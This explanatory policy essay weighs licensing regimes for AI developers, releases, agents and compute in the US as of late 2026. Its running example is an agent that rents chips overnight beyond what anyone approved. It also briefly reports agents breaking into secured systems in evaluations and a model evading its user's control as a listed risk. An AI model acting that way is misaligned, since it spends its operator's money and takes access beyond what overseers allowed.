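Suppose the logistics firm were in Ohio and its agent rented the eight H100s in Texas. The model, the customer and the chips would all be in the United States, so export controls would hardly matter unless the firm shared controlled technology with foreign staff. To regulate that agent through licensing, the government would need a license that applies even when nothing crosses a border. It could license the company that develops the AI, the release of a model, the operation of an agent, or the purchase of computing power above a threshold. As of early December 2026, US federal law appears to require none of these licenses for general-purpose AI. The government has a voluntary review of new models, and members of Congress have made many proposals.

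### Four things a government could license

Under developer licensing, officials decide whether a company is fit to build AI at all. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released a framework for such licensing, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it is modeled on the oversight of national banks. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would need reapproval every ten years, and their executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

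The AI company in the running example would need a charter. It's unclear whether the framework vendor would need one too, because the proposal doesn't define "AI company". The logistics firm probably wouldn't, so nobody would examine its agent before it ordered chips.

To get a release license, the AI company would show a testing agency how the model performed on dangerous tasks, how well its safeguards held up and how the company protects the weights. The agency would decide before the logistics firm used the model, and it would test the model with tools it chose, not with the firm's cloud account and budget. A model could pass every hacking test and still rent eight chips at night, because renting chips with a valid key is ordinary behavior for a competent agent. The government could also make the framework vendor apply, but it would then have to decide whether the vendor needs a new license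 whenever a customer switches models.

The logistics firm itself would apply for a license to operate an agent. It could show which accounts the agent can use, which limits the cloud company enforces, who receives alerts and how someone can stop the agent. A national agency or the regulator of the firm's industry could decide whether to grant the license. This license would address the overnight order most directly, since it could require a person's approval before the agent rents advanced chips.

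Requiring a license for each running agent would be the hardest option to administer, because a firm can start 50 agents in a minute. A government could avoid most of the paperwork with a general license that covers anyone who meets published conditions, and require individual applications only for certain agents, such as those that control a power grid.

No prominent proposal in Congress would require a license to release or operate an AI agent, though two come close. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write standards for how organizations use agents securely. Sen. Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would let verified agents use major online platforms. If those platforms turned away all other agents, verification could become a sort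 of operating license for shopping and booking.

The buyer of a large amount of computing power would need a compute license. To get one, it would have to show who it is, what it plans to train or run, and how it will protect the result. The Commerce Department would be the obvious agency to decide, since it already licenses chip exports. Unlike a know-your-customer check, a license requirement would make the buyer wait for permission. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it could stop a developer before it trained a dangerous model, but it would not cover a small rental like the logistics firm's.

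### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level.

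The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. The order sets no date for public release, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

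Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only how officials may read that section. It doesn't remove powers that agencies have under other laws, so Commerce could send its letter to Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

The administration finished the framework in early August (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but didn't plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no criteria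 for covered models appear to have become public since.

The public may also learn less about the tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order.

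Without the criteria, outsiders have to guess which models the order covers. The law firm Steptoe expects it to cover highly capable general-purpose models with advanced cyber abilities, but not routine business models. The order might therefore cover the model behind the logistics firm's agent, but only because of the model's hacking skills. The order doesn't call for measuring how well a model opens accounts, spends money or rents servers.

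In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a smaller group of approved organizations, according to press reports cited by HSF Kramer. Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement, evidently from OpenAI, that the company had shown the government what its new models could do and was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners". The company called this a short-term step, expected wider availability within weeks, and hoped to develop a "repeatable process for future model releases" with the administration.

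The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, didn't add an approval step. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways, the commitment most relevant to agents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditors. A company that breaks its promise doesn't lose permission to sell its products.

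The accord says it may make sense to turn these promises into law "over time". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary on 4 December. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### Does the threat of export controls make the review a license?

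Several law firms doubt that the review is really voluntary. HSF Kramer argues that a developer takes a significant risk by staying out, because the government could impose export controls at the last minute. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials will use the review to impose "soft mandates" or get concessions from developers. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* adds that refusing could damage a company's reputation.

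The events of June partly support this view. One letter from the Commerce Department took two products off the market in an evening, and two weeks later another developer, OpenAI, limited a release because the government asked. Few companies would find it easy to refuse after that. Still, OpenAI may have had its own security reasons for starting small, and a single staged release is weak evidence of a settled practice.

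According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but it still received the June directive. An ordinary license would have protected it better, because a license holder can usually sell on the stated terms until the authority revokes the license through some procedure. Under the executive order, the test is classified, officials don't have to approve anything by a certain date, and companies gain no rights they can enforce in court. So a developer may bear much of the burden of a license without the security that normally comes with one.

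In August, five Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's oversight of AI models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They gave the administration 30 days to explain the process and standards it uses to decide whether to restrict a model's development, release, export or customer access (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

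The threat works best against developers of closed models with many foreign customers or employees. It is much weaker against anyone who has already published a model's weights, because the EAR doesn't cover published weights. It also relies on a doubtful legal theory that Anthropic chose not to challenge in court. For a few large American developers, the review is probably close to a license as long as none of them sues, but it has little effect on anyone else.

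### Bills that would require testing or approval

The bill closest to a release license in the outgoing Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a system without doing so, including as open source, would pay at least $1 million a day.

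The bill only requires developers to participate and provide information. It doesn't require a system to pass, although Reason (2025) describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". A developer could apparently release a system right after receiving a terrible report on it. A true license might come later, since the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan that includes licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing.

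The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would license auditors instead of models. Developers that meet certain revenue and spending thresholds would have to publish a safety framework, and the largest would also need assessments from outside organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. According to Crowell & Moring, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

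The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its user's control. The logistics firm's agent, which ran up a few hundred dollars in charges, falls far below this threshold. Adding a new feature to a model can count as a "substantial modification" if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving a model the ability to run commands on other computers might qualify, so the bill could apply when a developer turns a chatbot into an agent.

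A draft bill from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). Under Anthropic's own draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, DC, and no other agency could suspend it (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). This would have ruled out a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, at least if a court read that letter as a suspension.

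| Proposal | Sponsor | What the government could require or stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Participation in testing before release | Introduced September 2025 and sent to committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | Audits, and emergency orders against a model | Pending; Rep. Lori Trahan is reworking it |
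| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new agency exists | Introduced September 2026 |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal | A charter for each AI company, and approval of high-risk systems | Framework, not introduced |
| Senate negotiators' draft | None announced | Blocking of unsafe models | Draft |
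| Anthropic's draft | None announced | A court order to halt a model | Private draft |

The Sanders and Casar bill could cover more than its name suggests. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorization, among other criteria. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents already did that in their 2026 evaluations, so whether the bill covers those agents depends on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

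None of these bills is likely to become law soon. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse with this Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. But Trump could veto it, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

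### Duties without a license

Governments can also regulate a model without approving it first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and foreign laws on advanced models commonly require developers to adopt a safety framework, disclose it, assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nearly all the laws it examined also require developers to protect model weights.

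The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes this approach to general-purpose models. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, with lighter duties for most open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American bills, poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model, but the Commission can later fine the provider or make it withdraw the model.

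The Act has no separate category for agents. How strictly it regulates an agent depends largely on the provider's intended use. An agent built to screen job applicants is high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, its provider will need to complete a conformity assessment before selling it, and can usually do the assessment itself. An agent that plans shipping routes probably isn't high-risk, even if it can rent a server in another country without asking anyone.

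### The case for approval

Supporters of domestic licensing can point to the firm in Ohio. If its agent attacked a hospital's network, the damage would be the same whether the attack came from Texas or Malaysia. An export rule would not cover the attack from Texas, because no chip or software would have crossed a border. A license to operate the agent would apply in both places, and would still apply if the agent moved its work abroad.

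Opponents would reply that domestic misuse is already illegal. The June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to take data unlawfully. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would also allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of agents that hack. Both measures target harmful conduct without restricting the shipping firm.

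But they mostly work after the damage is done, and many operators couldn't pay for the damage from a serious attack. These limits are the strongest reason to require approval before release, and they apply most clearly to open weights, which a developer can't take back. For a hosted model, a staged release may give much of the same protection.

Acting early also helps only if the tests are good and the agency has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models but let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. But without a deadline, a short-staffed agency could delay harmless products for months. Supporters can fairly answer that this is a reason to fund the agency, but Congress would have to do so before the license took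 effect.

### The case against approval

A general-purpose agent has no single use for a regulator to judge, so an official who approves it has to guess what its users will do. Supporters of licensing could reply that a driver's license doesn't list the driver's destinations, and that an agent's license can set conditions that make sense for almost any use, such as an enforced spending limit and a way to shut the agent down. This answer works well for operating licenses but less well for release licenses, because the agency still has to decide how dangerous a model is without knowing which tools people will attach to it.

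Licensing also tends to favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and outside auditors and can withstand a delay of several months. The proposals try to address this by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company that spent only $900 million on AI in that period would be exempt, even if its model were as capable as those of the developers covered. A threshold based on the model's abilities would close this gap, but a small company with one very capable model would then face the full cost of complying.

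Exemptions don't remove the risk of favoritism. Under Executive Order 14409, officials help choose which companies get a new model early, and early access can be worth a lot to a bank or a security company. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder for officials to reward their friends, but the voluntary review appears to have neither.

The objection about open-source software is harder to answer. A new license requirement can't recall an agent framework that thousands of people have already copied, and one based on training compute wouldn't cover a framework anyway. A developer in another country could also publish a model without applying for a US license. Supporters can reply that Congress could still require licenses for new releases, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill partly does by including open-source systems, and could put conditions on American companies that host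 or operate the old ones.

This reply is good enough for businesses, which have addresses, bank accounts and something to lose. The firm in Ohio would probably follow the conditions even if its framework were free. Someone who wants to use the same framework for an attack wouldn't apply for a license, and only the company that rents out the servers might stop them.
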